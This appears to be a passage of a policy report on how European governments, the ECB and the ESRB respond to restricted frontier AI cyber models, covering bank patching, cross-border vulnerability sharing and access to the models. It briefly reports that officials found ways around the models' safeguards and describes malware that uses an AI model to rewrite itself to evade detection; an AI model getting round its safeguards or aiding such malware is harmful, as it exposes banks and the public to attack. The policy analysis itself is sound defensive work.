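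Despite this work at home, German officials presented the problem as more than a German one. Theurer wanted a European request, and Plattner spoke in April of "national and European security and sovereignty". In October she accused all the big AI developers, American and Chinese, of paying too little attention to security. She called for rules that go beyond voluntary promises and for a body to check that developers follow them, according to dpa-AFX's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor* (2026). She wanted the rules to establish who owns an AI agent, who gave it its task and what it may do. A German rule of this kind would do little about an agent run from another country.

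The clearest German call for more national capacity came from Bitkom, the digital industry association, which proposed an independent German AI security institute like Britain's so that the government could judge for itself what the best models can do (Euro Security's *Germany’s AI security needs its own centre of excellence* (2026)). Such an institute would give Germany expert testing to offer developers, but it could also work for other countries.

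### France and Italy

France's cyber agency, ANSSI, answers to the prime minister's office and is separate from the intelligence services. It divides AI and cybersecurity into protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to defend other systems, and defending against attackers who use AI. *AI and Cybersecurity*, a short note from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, applied this division to the debate over Mythos.

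Before the model's release, ANSSI's incident-response team, CERT-FR (2026), had examined how attackers use AI. Its examples included Promptflux, a malicious program that uses Google's Gemini model to rewrite its own code every hour so that security software won't recognise it. The team thought building such a program took considerable skill. The BSI's June advisory emphasised less skilled attackers, and so described a wider danger.

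A position paper in May from Campus Cyber (2026), a French cybersecurity hub that does not speak for the government, went further. It warned that such models would pose a systemic risk to all cyber defences once they move from the laboratory to the market, and would permanently change Europe's security industry. It said defenders' most urgent task was to adopt new methods quickly, such as searching for flaws on a massive scale and automatically testing the routes an attacker might take. French companies therefore have reason to want capable models, but this does not explain why France should negotiate without its neighbours.

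Italy has an unusually centralised system. The annual report to parliament by its cyber agency, ACN, covers a national incident-response team, an interministerial committee, a crisis group and a "national cyber security perimeter" of organisations with special duties. If ACN learned of a serious flaw, it would already have a network for warning the operators most at risk. ACN and the research ministry also put €12 million into skills, research and infrastructure, according to a June news round-up headed *Anthropic to Open Mythos AI to EU’s ENISA*. On 29 May the governor of the Bank of Italy expressed alarm, in what the economist Ignazio Angeloni called the usual veiled language, but he did not ask for an Italian deal.

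### The Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Poland

One country can help the others by moving first, as the Netherlands has done. In 2013 its cyber agency published guidance on how people who discover a flaw should report it and how organisations should respond. NIS2, adopted in 2022, requires every EU state to appoint a coordinator for such reports. In 2016 the Dutch central bank began having specialists simulate attacks on the country's financial firms. The ECB turned the idea into a European framework two years later, and DORA made such tests compulsory for selected firms.

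A good Dutch agreement with Anthropic could likewise give other governments a model to copy. But the earlier Dutch ideas took six to ten years to reach EU law, while Anthropic's partners moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 after two months.

Spain's government publicly took the opposite approach, with Cuerpo wanting the EU to seek access as a whole. But Spain still has its own agencies to advise Spanish organisations. INCIBE helps companies and the public, while CCN-CERT, part of the intelligence service, protects public bodies.

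Sweden and Poland have a stronger reason to make their own arrangements, because anything ECB Banking Supervision obtained for its banks would not automatically reach either country. Sweden placed its national cyber security centre inside its signals intelligence agency, the FRA, in 2024. Poland divides the work among a research institute, the internal security agency and the defence ministry. An agency inside an intelligence service may receive American secrets more easily but be less free to share them.

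Angeloni lists Spain, the Netherlands and Sweden among the countries covered by Anthropic's expansion of Mythos access in June. Anthropic admitted individual organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements (MLex's *Anthropic expands Mythos access to 150 new organizations in 15 countries* (2026)), so the listing is not evidence that these countries' governments negotiated national deals.

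### Angeloni's case for European checks

Angeloni (2026), a former member of the ECB's supervisory board, replies most directly to the national approach in *AI's Cyber Threat Demands a European Response*, an essay for Bocconi University in Milan. He argues that checks on banks "must be European, not merely national", because banks are so closely linked that a weakness in one is a weakness in the whole system. He wants the ECB to lead a one-off review with a short deadline and outside technical help, if possible from Anthropic. Banks would use the model to find existing flaws and build better defences, and would share what they learned rather than treat it as a competitive advantage.

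To judge his argument, suppose a supplier in Vienna sells the same loan program to 60 banks in Austria, Germany, Poland and Sweden. A German bank searches the program with a restricted model and finds a flaw that lets an outsider change account balances. The bank tells the German authorities, who warn the other German banks, which switch off the affected function while the supplier writes a patch.

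Banks in the other three countries don't yet know about the flaw. Once the supplier releases the patch, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. The German banks have already prepared and can install the patch on the first day. A Polish bank may need two weeks to test it, longer than the eight days attackers took on average in the second quarter. If criminals then empty accounts in Poland, German banks with Polish customers may lose money too.

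Angeloni is therefore right that national checks are not enough for this kind of software. Four separate searches would also waste effort if they all found the same flaw, although teams using different methods might catch flaws that one central team would miss. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, also concluded that international coordination can help authorities as firms use frontier models to find and fix flaws.

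However, his remedy is too narrow for the same example. The ECB does not directly supervise small savings banks, most Polish and Swedish banks or the supplier in Vienna, so national supervisors and cyber agencies would have to reach all of them. A national check would also be enough for a program that one German bank wrote and nobody else uses.

Linking the review to the ECB's annual assessment of each bank, as Angeloni proposes, creates a further difficulty, because that assessment helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. A bank that expects to be penalised for every weakness it reveals has a reason to search less thoroughly or to understate what it finds. The ECB could avoid this by penalising banks that fail to repair flaws rather than banks that find many.

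### How news of a flaw crosses borders

European countries already have ways to pass on a warning about the Viennese program. Each has at least one computer security incident response team, or CSIRT, which receives reports and helps organisations under attack. These teams and the one that protects the EU's institutions belong to the CSIRTs network, for which ENISA provides the secretariat. They use the network to share information about incidents, threats and vulnerabilities, and to coordinate their response when several countries are at risk.

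Under NIS2, each country's coordinating CSIRT can mediate between whoever found the flaw and the supplier. The German bank could report the flaw to the German CSIRT, which could contact the supplier and agree on when to publish the details. If the flaw could seriously affect organisations in several countries, their coordinating CSIRTs are supposed to work together where appropriate. They could then warn banks in Poland and Sweden before the patch comes out.

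The main weakness is that much of this depends on the national team's judgement. NIS2 does not require a state to hand over information if disclosure would harm its essential national security interests. Intelligence services also usually share secrets on condition that the recipient does not pass them on without permission. If Germany received a finding from the NSA on those terms, its experts might know that Polish banks were in danger and be unable to warn them.

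Since 11 September, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that make software and connected devices to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The warning goes to a national CSIRT and ENISA. That CSIRT normally informs the teams in the other countries where the product is on sale, but it can delay this on security grounds. The duty would not apply to the loan program when the German bank first found the flaw, because no attacker had used it yet. For the same reason, it would not apply to most of the flaws a restricted model finds during a careful search.

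ENISA also runs a public database of vulnerabilities, which is useful once a flaw is known but unsuitable for flaws that are still secret and unpatched. EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises, coordinates the response to large attacks. DORA lets financial firms share threat information with each other but does not require them to.

All these channels depend on national teams that work well. France and Spain had still not written NIS2 into national law by June, according to the same news round-up. Companies there were therefore not yet bound by some of NIS2's new duties, but the two countries' CSIRTs remained in the network, which was set up under an earlier directive.

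Agencies also cooperate without going through Brussels. Before Mythos Preview appeared, ANSSI led a paper on the security risks of AI, and agencies from Germany, Italy, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Canada, South Korea and elsewhere co-signed it. A few agencies that trust each other could share findings the same way. This would be quicker than waiting for all 27 member states, though the countries left out might be those that most need help.

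### What smaller states can offer

Germany produces about a quarter of the EU's economic output and has a large cyber agency. A developer can gain customers, political goodwill and expert criticism from working with Germany, and Latvia can offer less of all three. If Germany and France made their own deals, the smaller states would also be left with a weaker joint request, because the two largest economies would no longer need it.

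A small country with useful expertise might interest a developer more than its market would suggest. Luxembourg's incident-response team, for example, leads the development of MISP, a program for sharing threat information that the BSI also uses. A small country would also need access for fewer organisations, which could help when computing power is scarce. Such scarcity was one of the White House's reasons in the spring for opposing access for about 70 more organisations, according to The Next Web.

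Since October, a well-staffed Latvian bank has been able to apply directly to Anthropic. A savings bank with two security employees would struggle to qualify for Red Team Access, so it would need someone else to search its code. If the Latvian government had no access either, the savings bank would depend on a foreign agency or company, and no EU law requires Germany's BSI to search a Latvian bank's software.

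## The case for strengthening defences before access arrives

A bank without access to a restricted model still has to keep attackers out of its systems. European Central Bank (ECB) supervisors therefore told euro-area banks not to wait for the outcome of talks with Anthropic. "Lack of access is not an excuse for inaction," Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, said on 13 May in the ECB interview *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026). He thought the banks' lack of access to Mythos Preview was unfortunate, but all the more reason for them to act.

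### Why the ECB told banks not to wait

Elderson said the time before attackers got similar tools was "likely short, maybe even very short", and that more capable models could follow quickly. Anthropic warned that adversaries could copy the ability within six to twelve months, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Counted from the spring, that meant between late 2026 and mid-2027. A bank that spent the summer waiting for a deal might get the model only shortly before criminals got a similar one.

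He also worried that the model could turn a patch into an attack within hours, a job that had taken people weeks. The Next Web reported that working backwards from a fix could take minutes. These figures describe what the best model can do. Attackers in general still took eight days on average in the second quarter, by the BSI's count, so a bank that installs patches in three days is much safer than one that takes a month.

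Banks usually leave minor flaws for a later update, and Elderson wanted that to stop because the model can combine them. Suppose one flaw in a bank's website reveals staff usernames, a second allows unlimited password guesses, and a third lets any employee's account change an administrator's settings. A security team might reasonably rate each flaw as minor, but an attacker who used all three in turn could take over the website.

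He told banks to use the AI tools they already had to search harder for flaws, and to plan for more frequent and severe disruption. The plans should cover attacks on services that banks depend on, such as electricity.

Part of his case would hold even if Mythos Preview were less capable than Anthropic claimed, because slow patching and outdated software were already dangerous before April. Bloomberg's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026) reports that Elderson told the Financial Times the ECB had been raising cybersecurity problems with banks for years and that these now needed faster attention.

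### The meeting of 26 May

Elderson organised an online meeting on 26 May to help banks prepare action plans. More than 300 people from industry, the public sector and trade associations took part, according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB hosts online meeting on AI cybersecurity challenge* (2026).

An American bank that had used Mythos Preview gave a presentation. Canepa reported for Reuters that Luis de Guindos, then in his last week as the ECB's vice-president, disclosed this the next day without naming the bank. De Guindos said that small banks as well as large ones had to spend more on cybersecurity.

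At the presentation, European banks heard from someone who had used the model, which is probably more useful to a security team than a briefing from the company selling it. The ECB also encouraged American banks to share what they had found, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*. The ECB supervises the euro-area subsidiaries of some of these banks, including JPMorgan Chase, but has no power over their head offices in New York. Any findings the American banks shared would help European banks only where both run the same software.

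Elderson suggested that banks without access could learn something by watching what those that had it were doing. For example, if several American banks suddenly began replacing the same legacy file-transfer program, a European bank might want to check its own copy.

### What the ECB asked for in July

On 7 July the ECB asked banks to act on this advice. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) told the chief executives of the significant banks to assess the threat at once and submit an action plan by 31 October. The letter went to 110 institutions, according to The Star's *ECB presses banks on AI defence plans* (2026). Cyprus Mail reported that access restrictions still excluded euro-area banks at the time.

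Each plan had to set out specific measures, the people responsible, the resources and the dates for completion. The bank sent it to its joint supervisory team, which is made up of the ECB and national officials who oversee that bank. The team would discuss the plan with the bank and monitor progress. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) describes the ECB as using DORA to scrutinise banks' cyber defences. DORA already required banks to manage these risks, but they now had a deadline for showing how they would do so.

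Buch described the threat as a long-term change that was not "tied to any single tool", and she didn't ask banks to obtain a restricted model. Her letter meant the following work for the large bank in Madrid.

The bank needs to list its equipment and software, including suppliers' programs and open-source components, to find out what attackers could reach, and to expose as few systems as possible to the internet. It should repair the outermost systems first, such as the gateways through which staff log in from home, and then its cloud services and internal systems. It also needs to allow for attacks that start inside the bank.

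The bank had to install more patches, and install them faster. Buch expected suppliers and open-source developers to release more fixes, so the bank would need enough staff to install them and a quick way to approve emergency changes. Where a supplier ran the system, the contract had to allow for patching at the same speed. The bank could use AI tools to look for flaws if it first weighed the risks and kept people in charge.

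It had to notice intruders sooner, by keeping a closer watch on its network traffic and on the records of who uses which program.

The board had to check that the bank had enough money, staff and tools for all this, and to decide how much cyber risk it was willing to accept. Staff, customers and suppliers needed suitable training. The bank also had to ask its technology suppliers how ready they were, because it stays fully accountable for work it outsources.

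Other measures would take longer. Buch told banks to assume that attackers will get through the outer defences. The Madrid bank should divide its network into sections, so that an attacker who breaks into the meeting-room booking system can't move on to payments. It should continuously check every user, device and program, even those already inside the network. It should replace old systems that no longer receive updates or, where that's impossible, give them extra protection. Its programmers should give security due weight alongside delivery dates.

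Finally, the bank has to be able to recover. It should test its backups and practise for difficult cases, such as an attack that exploits several zero-day vulnerabilities at once or the failure of a cloud provider. It should also exchange information with other banks about flaws and attacks, using secure channels.

This is a lot of work for the same few specialists, and Buch offered them some relief. The ECB moved its annual questionnaire on banks' IT risks from September 2026 to February 2027. It would also consider, bank by bank, whether to adjust inspections and detailed reviews. Banks could also delay some fixes that supervisors had demanded earlier, if these lay outside the letter's priorities and took up much of the security staff's time. They had to fix open findings within those priorities without delay, including those from the ECB's 2024 exercise on how banks would cope with a cyberattack.

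The delay means the ECB will get its yearly survey of banks' IT five months late, just when the risks are changing quickly. That is probably worthwhile if the staff who would have filled in the questionnaire also install patches, but at a large bank these may well be different people.

### What the ECB has reported about the plans

The plans were due nine days before the finance ministers met on 9 November. The ECB sent the ministers a paper, *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), that dealt partly with AI. In it, ECB supervisors said they were assessing the plans to identify areas for improvement and would share good practices with the industry. They did not say how many plans they had received or judge the plans' quality, which would have been early with about 110 banks to cover.

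Buch had promised in July to compare the plans and send the conclusions to all significant banks. The comparison could help even a well-run bank. If it needs three days to approve an emergency patch and learns that most others need six hours, its security chief has a strong argument to take to the board.

Reuters' *EZB* (2026), a report on the ECB's annual assessment of banks published on 19 November, contains no results from the action plans, but the assessment indicates how much work remained. The ECB found deficiencies in cybersecurity, supplier management or IT controls at 92% of the banks it supervises, according to Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026). Walker's *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (2026) reports that nearly three quarters received poor supervisory scores. The 92% covers a wide range of problems, so it doesn't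 show how many banks criminals could easily break into. But it supports Elderson's point that banks had plenty to repair even without Mythos Preview.

The ECB imposed about half as many new corrective measures as the year before, and 12% of them dealt with operational risk, which includes IT failures. Europa Press attributed the fall to a simpler procedure that concentrates on the most severe risks. Many banks were probably also still working through older demands. According to Reuters, Buch said banks had to fix their open findings.

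CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026) reports on a chapter of the ECB's Financial Stability Review. Malicious acts accounted for a fairly small share of major cyber incidents at euro-area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026, and most of those had little effect. About a fifth of incidents began at an outside provider. The period includes about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the announcement was not followed by a sudden wave of successful attacks on banks. But these figures are a poor guide to the risk of a rare and very large attack, which worries the ECB most. In the same chapter, the ECB recommended telling customers to keep "sufficient cash" in case an attack hit their bank.

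### How a cyberattack becomes a financial crisis

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published its warning on the same day as Buch's letter. The ECB was concerned with what each bank should do, while the ESRB looked at what happens when many banks are in trouble at once. Its background note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), explains how that could happen.

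Banks have relied on having time to patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Someone who finds a serious flaw often gives the supplier 90 days to write a patch before publishing the details. Attackers then used to need more time to build a working attack and adapt it to a particular bank. The ESRB reported that the newest models can shorten this process to much less than a day. A bank may then be unable to test and install a patch before an attack arrives.

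The number of flaws matters as much as the speed. Suppose a bank can test 50 patches a week and normally receives 40. If the number rises to 120, the backlog grows by 70 a week and reaches 280 after four weeks. The bank can then leave systems exposed or risk breaking them by installing untested patches. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, and the ESRB cites estimates that it cost the largest American companies over $5 billion.

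This is a problem for Elderson's advice to treat even minor flaws as urgent. If every flaw is urgent, a bank can't decide which to fix first. In her letter, Buch was more careful and told banks to patch according to risk, starting with the systems most exposed to attackers.

Trouble at one bank can spread to others through shared software and payment links. It can also spread through a loss of confidence, because worried customers may withdraw their money from banks that nobody has attacked. Disruption can also spread when an organisation with no ready substitute, such as one that runs a payment or settlement system, stops working.

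The ESRB illustrated this with three invented scenarios, in order of severity, and attached no probability to any of them.

In the mildest scenario, criminals use AI to steal from smaller banks, investment firms and crypto companies. No single attack threatens the financial system. Some crypto companies go bankrupt and the authorities have to wind up or rescue one bank, but most of the damage comes from the reaction to the attacks. Customers of other small banks become nervous and move their deposits to larger ones. Rating agencies then downgrade the small banks, which have to pay more to borrow, and more money leaves.

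The second scenario is about spying. A few powerful states have the best models, and their intelligence services break into the systems of most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. Payments continue as normal. Banks notice odd system behaviour but mostly attribute it to technical noise, while the ECB and several national central banks believe nobody has got in. Foreign competitors use the stolen information to win contracts, and European banks gradually lose business without knowing why.

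In the worst case, a hostile state obtains a model and secretly breaks into the systems that handle payments, clearing and settlement. Intelligence services know about the model but expect attacks on the defence industry, energy and water. When the state fears that others will soon have the model too, it attacks early, spreads false information to frighten the public and leaks the model to criminals and activists. Banks then face a failed payment system, a panic and a wave of opportunistic attacks at the same time.

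Better patching would help against the criminals in the first scenario. In the second, closer monitoring and dividing the network would matter more, because the intruders are already inside. No single bank could prevent the third, because the attack is on infrastructure that all banks share. The ESRB wrote that efforts by individual institutions would not be enough and that there was no fully effective way to contain the risk.

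In all three of the ESRB's scenarios, European authorities or companies lack proper access to the models, which is part of why they respond badly. The ESRB's warning, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), therefore calls for measures to give the EU and its member states "adequate and proportionate access" to new models. It also warns that giving access to only some kinds of institution or only some countries would fragment the EU's financial market. The ESRB supports stronger defences but does not agree that access can wait.

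The ESRB also asked supervisors to make sure that payment and settlement systems are protected, that bank boards take the threat seriously, and that cyber tests reflect what the new models can do. It pointed to a framework that European financial authorities already have for sharing information and coordinating during a major cyber incident, and promised to reassess the danger every quarter.

### One flaw in three banks

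Suppose a supplier publishes a patch on a Monday morning in November for the gateway that bank employees use to log in from home. By evening, attackers have used the patch to build a working attack. The large bank in Madrid, a small savings bank in Bavaria and a Polish bank in Kraków all run the gateway. DORA applies to all three, but they have different supervisors, and only one had to send the ECB a plan.

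| Bank | Direct supervisor | Advice or instruction | Date for a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank, Madrid | ECB, with the Bank of Spain | Buch's letter of 7 July | 31 October 2026 |
| Savings bank, Bavaria | BaFin, with the Bundesbank | BaFin's advice of 24 June; appeal by the three EU financial authorities in July | No ECB deadline |
| Polish bank, Kraków | KNF, the Polish supervisor | Appeal by the three EU financial authorities in July; any KNF guidance | No ECB deadline |

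The Madrid bank should be the best prepared. It had to submit a plan by 31 October, about two weeks earlier, and gateways of this kind were among the first things Buch told banks to protect. But it did not have to finish the work by then. If the bank gave itself until March to speed up its patching, it could have met every ECB deadline and still be exposed that Monday.

Buch wrote to significant banks, not to the Bavarian savings bank. National supervisors understood the letter the same way, including Austria's FMA in *ECB urges banks to draw up action plans addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The savings bank may still have heard much the same from BaFin in June.

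How quickly a German savings bank can patch depends largely on its IT provider, which for most of them is Finanz Informatik. If the provider runs the gateway, it could install the patch for hundreds of banks overnight, and the savings bank might be safe before the bank in Madrid. But a mistake by the provider would expose all of them at once. According to CNA, the ECB thought in November that large providers could make banks safer because they often have privileged access to frontier models and know how to use them. It also saw risks, because many of these providers are based outside the EU and banks come to depend on them.

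The Kraków bank is outside the ECB's supervision unless it belongs to a euro-area group and receives the demands through its parent company. The KNF would have to set any similar deadline for it. The July appeal by the three EU financial authorities did cover Polish banks. The authorities also invited national supervisors to take the new risks into account, according to European Pensions' *ESAs urge financial entities to adapt cybersecurity capabilities following ESRB AI warning*. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) noted that they were working with those supervisors on common expectations. If these expectations are as detailed as Buch's letter and come with a date, they would close most of the gap between the three banks.

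The attackers can try all three gateways that evening, regardless of which supervisor each bank has, and concentrate on whichever is still open. The ESRB wrote that the weakest link in the chain may affect the stability of the whole system. A deadline for the significant banks alone leaves out many of the small institutions that criminals target in the ESRB's first scenario.

### Preparing for a tool that banks can't test

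The security chief of the Madrid bank might fairly object that the ECB was asking her to prepare for Mythos Preview without being allowed to try it. Unable to run the model against her own payment system and see what it finds, she would not know whether to spend a €20 million budget on replacing an old program or on hiring more people to install patches. De Guindos's advice to spend more everywhere doesn't help her choose.

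American banks' experience suggests that she is missing something. By mid-May, those with early access were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses that Mythos Preview had flagged, according to a Reuters report cited by Insurance Journal (2026). These banks are rich and have large security teams, so European banks probably had similar unknown flaws. There is disagreement about how much of this work other AI tools could do.

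Still, she can test a lot without the model. She could pretend that the gateway has a serious flaw and time how long her staff take to find every copy, approve a patch and install it. She could have a colleague log in to the meeting-room system and try to reach the payment system from there. She could restore a backup and see whether it works. These exercises test the bank's response, which matters whether the attacker uses Mythos Preview, another model or none.

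She also has some second-hand knowledge of the model. Buch attached a list of 13 pieces of international guidance to her letter. Five were from Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview in April. The Madrid bank can learn from such advice what sort of attack to expect, but not where the flaws in its own code are.

Banks would need much of this preparation even with access, because someone has to fix the flaws the model finds. Those that followed the ECB's advice should therefore be able to make better use of a restricted model when they get one.

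Preparation does less to protect the code that the bank's own staff wrote. Each month the bank goes without a capable model, an attacker might get one first. Good patching also doesn't remove a disadvantage that Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, described in November. He said AI could favour attackers in the short term because financial firms may face higher costs and more restrictions when they use it for defence, according to dpa-AFX's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

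There is also a political risk that governments will feel less pressure to negotiate for access if banks appear to be coping. Elderson didn't want that, and he said publicly that the banks' exclusion was a problem.

The ECB may find it harder to explain why banks should act quickly this time, because it has raised some of the same weaknesses for years. An October deadline and the attention of chief executives probably help, but banks can write a plan without fixing the weaknesses. For 2027 to 2029, the ECB has announced inspections of banks' cybersecurity and outside providers, simulated attacks under DORA and reviews of the threat from AI, Europa Press reported. Until those begin, its supervisors will rely largely on what the banks tell them.

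## The case for reducing dependence on American developers

Anthropic and the American government decide whether a bank can use a restricted model, and either can later withdraw access, however well the bank has prepared. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, warned on 30 November that dependence on foreign AI would leave Europe's progress "at the mercy of others", according to Yeni Şafak's *Von der Leyen urges Europe to accelerate AI adoption and tech sovereignty*.

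People who share her worry think a successful request to Anthropic would solve only part of the problem. They want common European terms for access, a fallback for when access ends and, eventually, capable European models. The Commission's Action Plan of 7 July covers all of these, though mostly as intentions.

### Three weeks without the models

The best evidence for this position is the American order of 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only that week, according to an Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The order reportedly applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that the company called the order disproportionate.

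Journalists gave different reasons for the order. In *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, Chow (2026) reported that officials had found ways around the models' safeguards. Euronews (2026) connected the order to tests in which Mythos found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive American government systems within a few hours. European customers couldn't check either explanation and had no say in the decision.

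By 1 July the US Commerce Department had lifted the ban, restoring Europeans' access to the models, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, report malicious activity immediately, and coordinate with the government on safety and release procedures for all current and future models. This gave Washington more influence over when Europeans would get new models.

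One of the two models had been public for only three days before the shutdown, and few organisations could use the other. This makes it hard to believe IO+'s claim that the shutdown severely disrupted European research because many institutions had built the two models into their work. A warning about a "kill switch" from Philippe Baptiste, the French research minister, is more convincing, because a shutdown would do more harm once laboratories and banks had used such a model for a year.

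How much a bank would lose depends on what it uses the model for. Suppose the large bank in Madrid had been searching its payment code with Mythos 5 and had found 300 possible flaws by 12 June. It could carry on with repairs from that list, but it would have to leave the rest of the code unsearched until July. A bank that had the model check every software change before release would be worse off, because it would have to stop releasing changes or release them unchecked.

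A better contract would give the bank little protection. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advised lawyers to review the clauses on suspension, export controls and force majeure, which covers events outside a party's control. The right wording might get the bank its money back, but no contract can make Anthropic break American law. DORA already requires banks to have an exit plan for outside technology services that support critical functions. If the Madrid bank relied on Mythos 5 to protect its payments, it would therefore need a fallback whatever the EU decided.

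A second American developer would be a useful fallback if Anthropic alone withdrew access. OpenAI put up fewer obstacles when the Commission wanted to test GPT-5.5, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026). But a future American order could cover both companies.

### How firm the Action Plan's promises are

None of the new measures in the Action Plan is binding. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that she would propose no new legislation with it and would concentrate on enforcing existing rules, The Record reported. The main measures range from money already committed to ideas that the Commission has only promised to consider:

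| Measure | Status | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for access, with a fallback | Planned; voluntary for developers | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Joint purchase of access | Only explored | No date |
| Secure testing platform | Planned; users pay their own costs | Last quarter of 2026 |
| ENISA guidance and better handling of vulnerabilities | Planned | From the third quarter of 2026 |
| Pilot campaign for open-source software | Planned; voluntary for sponsors | Last quarter of 2026 |
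| Grand Challenge on repairing flaws | Planned | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Research on AI and cybersecurity | Funded, €200 million | By the end of 2027 |
| Investment in cyber and AI companies | Funded, as part of €100 million for defence technology | By the end of 2026 |
| Computing time for cyber defence | An aim | No date |
| Large EU fund for technology shares | Under consultation | No date |

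### The Blueprint for access

The European Commission accepted in the Action Plan that developers can have good safety reasons to restrict access to a model, but objected that applicants often don't know the criteria or process developers use to choose customers. Virkkunen wanted "clear, common and transparent" conditions, ABC Color reported.

The Blueprint is to set out criteria for different kinds of organisation. The Commission's examples are EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers. The Madrid bank should qualify as an operator of critical infrastructure. The supplier in Vienna whose loan program runs in 60 banks fits none of the examples well, although searching its code once would protect all 60. The list is not final, so the Commission could still add such suppliers.

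Applicants would also have to meet security criteria, so that a careless organisation doesn't let the model leak. The Commission wants a mechanism to speed up access for those that qualify. Developers would tell the EU early about planned programmes, and organisations with access would share what they learned.

Suppose a developer plans to admit 100 organisations to a programme in March and tells ENISA in January. ENISA could use the two months to tell national agencies, which would suggest candidates and help them meet the conditions. Without the warning, a Latvian power company might not hear about the programme until the places had gone. The Commission has not yet explained who would check the applicants or who would choose between them if there were too many.

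The Blueprint places no obligation on developers, although ABC Color reported in a headline that Brussels wanted to "force" technology companies to follow its rules. Developers might follow it anyway, because a reliable European list would save them some of the work of checking foreign applicants. The Commission also presents the Blueprint as a source of safety measures that could help developers meet their existing duties under the AI Act.

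However, Anthropic published its own criteria in October, before the Blueprint was ready. European banks are more likely to prepare for Anthropic's criteria, because meeting them can lead to access to a model. The Blueprint would be most useful if Anthropic agreed to treat a European check as evidence in its own review. Banks seeking the highest tier of access would still have to satisfy the US government.

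### What to do when access ends

The Blueprint should also list what the EU would do if a developer or a foreign government restricted or withdrew a model. This is the Commission's most direct response to the June shutdown, but the Action Plan gives no details. One purpose, according to ABC Color, is to stop companies from withholding sensitive information that could put the EU at risk.

On the first day of a shutdown, ENISA would need the list to include the hospitals, banks and power companies that relied on the model, and the other models that had done well on similar work. If an organisation had been halfway through examining a widely used program, somebody would have to take over the search. The EU would also need to know whom to call in Washington.

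An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, is a safer fallback in one respect, since nobody else can switch off a copy on the bank's own servers. Solicitors Journal compares the June order with American attempts to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, which failed because the software spread around the world. Frontier models are easier to control, because developers keep them on their own machines and most customers couldn't run them anyway. But open models such as the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen keep improving, so the restrictions may matter less over time.

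### Buying access together

The Commission promised only to "explore" whether EU funds and joint procurement could help it and the member states obtain access together. It named no budget, date or list of buyers. Joint procurement would change a firm's position in several ways:

| | The firm's own contract | A national contract | A joint EU contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | The developer decides | The government nominates, and the developer can refuse | The EU and governments nominate, and the developer can refuse |
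| Price | The firm bargains alone | A discount for one country's demand | Possibly a larger discount or an EU subsidy |
| Liability | The firm and developer agree who pays for damage | The state may take on some of the risk | Governments must first agree who takes on the risk |
| Queue | The firm applies when it is ready | The government sets priorities | Governments must agree on an order across borders |

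Price is probably the weakest reason to buy together. If 40 savings banks each needed €30,000 of computing time a year and got 10% off by buying as a group, each would save €3,000, a small part of the cost of employing someone to check the results. Eligibility matters more, because a savings bank with two security employees might fail a developer's checks on its own but get help under a joint contract that also paid for a specialist company to run the model.

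Liability is harder to share. If a test with the model crashed a bank's payment system for a day, the contract would determine whether the developer, the bank or a government paid. Under DORA, the bank would still be responsible to its supervisor, even if the Commission had signed the contract.

EU member states have bought goods together before. In 2020 the Commission negotiated with vaccine makers for all 27 governments, which agreed not to hold rival talks with the same companies. Small countries got the same price as large ones and a share based on their population, and governments took on part of the companies' liability. Malta did not have to bid against Germany, but joint buying did not increase the supply of vaccine, and in early 2021 AstraZeneca delivered far fewer doses than the EU expected. A joint contract for a restricted model would likewise share out scarce computing power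 more fairly without adding to it. A developer could also break such a contract more easily, because it can cut off a model at any time, whereas governments keep the vaccine they have received.

Vaccines are also an imperfect guide because governments were the buyers. Most banks are private companies, and the Commission can't simply buy software on their behalf. The EU's gas scheme, which began in 2023, may suit them better. Companies said how much gas they wanted, the EU matched them with sellers, and each company signed its own contract. If banks bought access to an AI model this way, the EU could pool their demand and negotiate standard terms, and each bank would agree the details of its own liability.

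### The testing platform

The secure testing platform, due by the end of the year, would include "cyber ranges", simulated copies of computer networks where a mistake does no harm. The Commission wants to reuse existing ranges where it can, and to borrow companies' ranges in return for summaries of the results. ENISA would decide who could use the platform and would combine users' findings.

The Madrid bank could use it to compare models. It might put 50 known flaws into a copy of its payment system and count how many Mythos 5 and an open-weight model each found. If the open model found 45, the bank would have a good fallback, but if it found only 10, the bank would know how much it stood to lose in another shutdown. Combined results would spare other banks some of this work.

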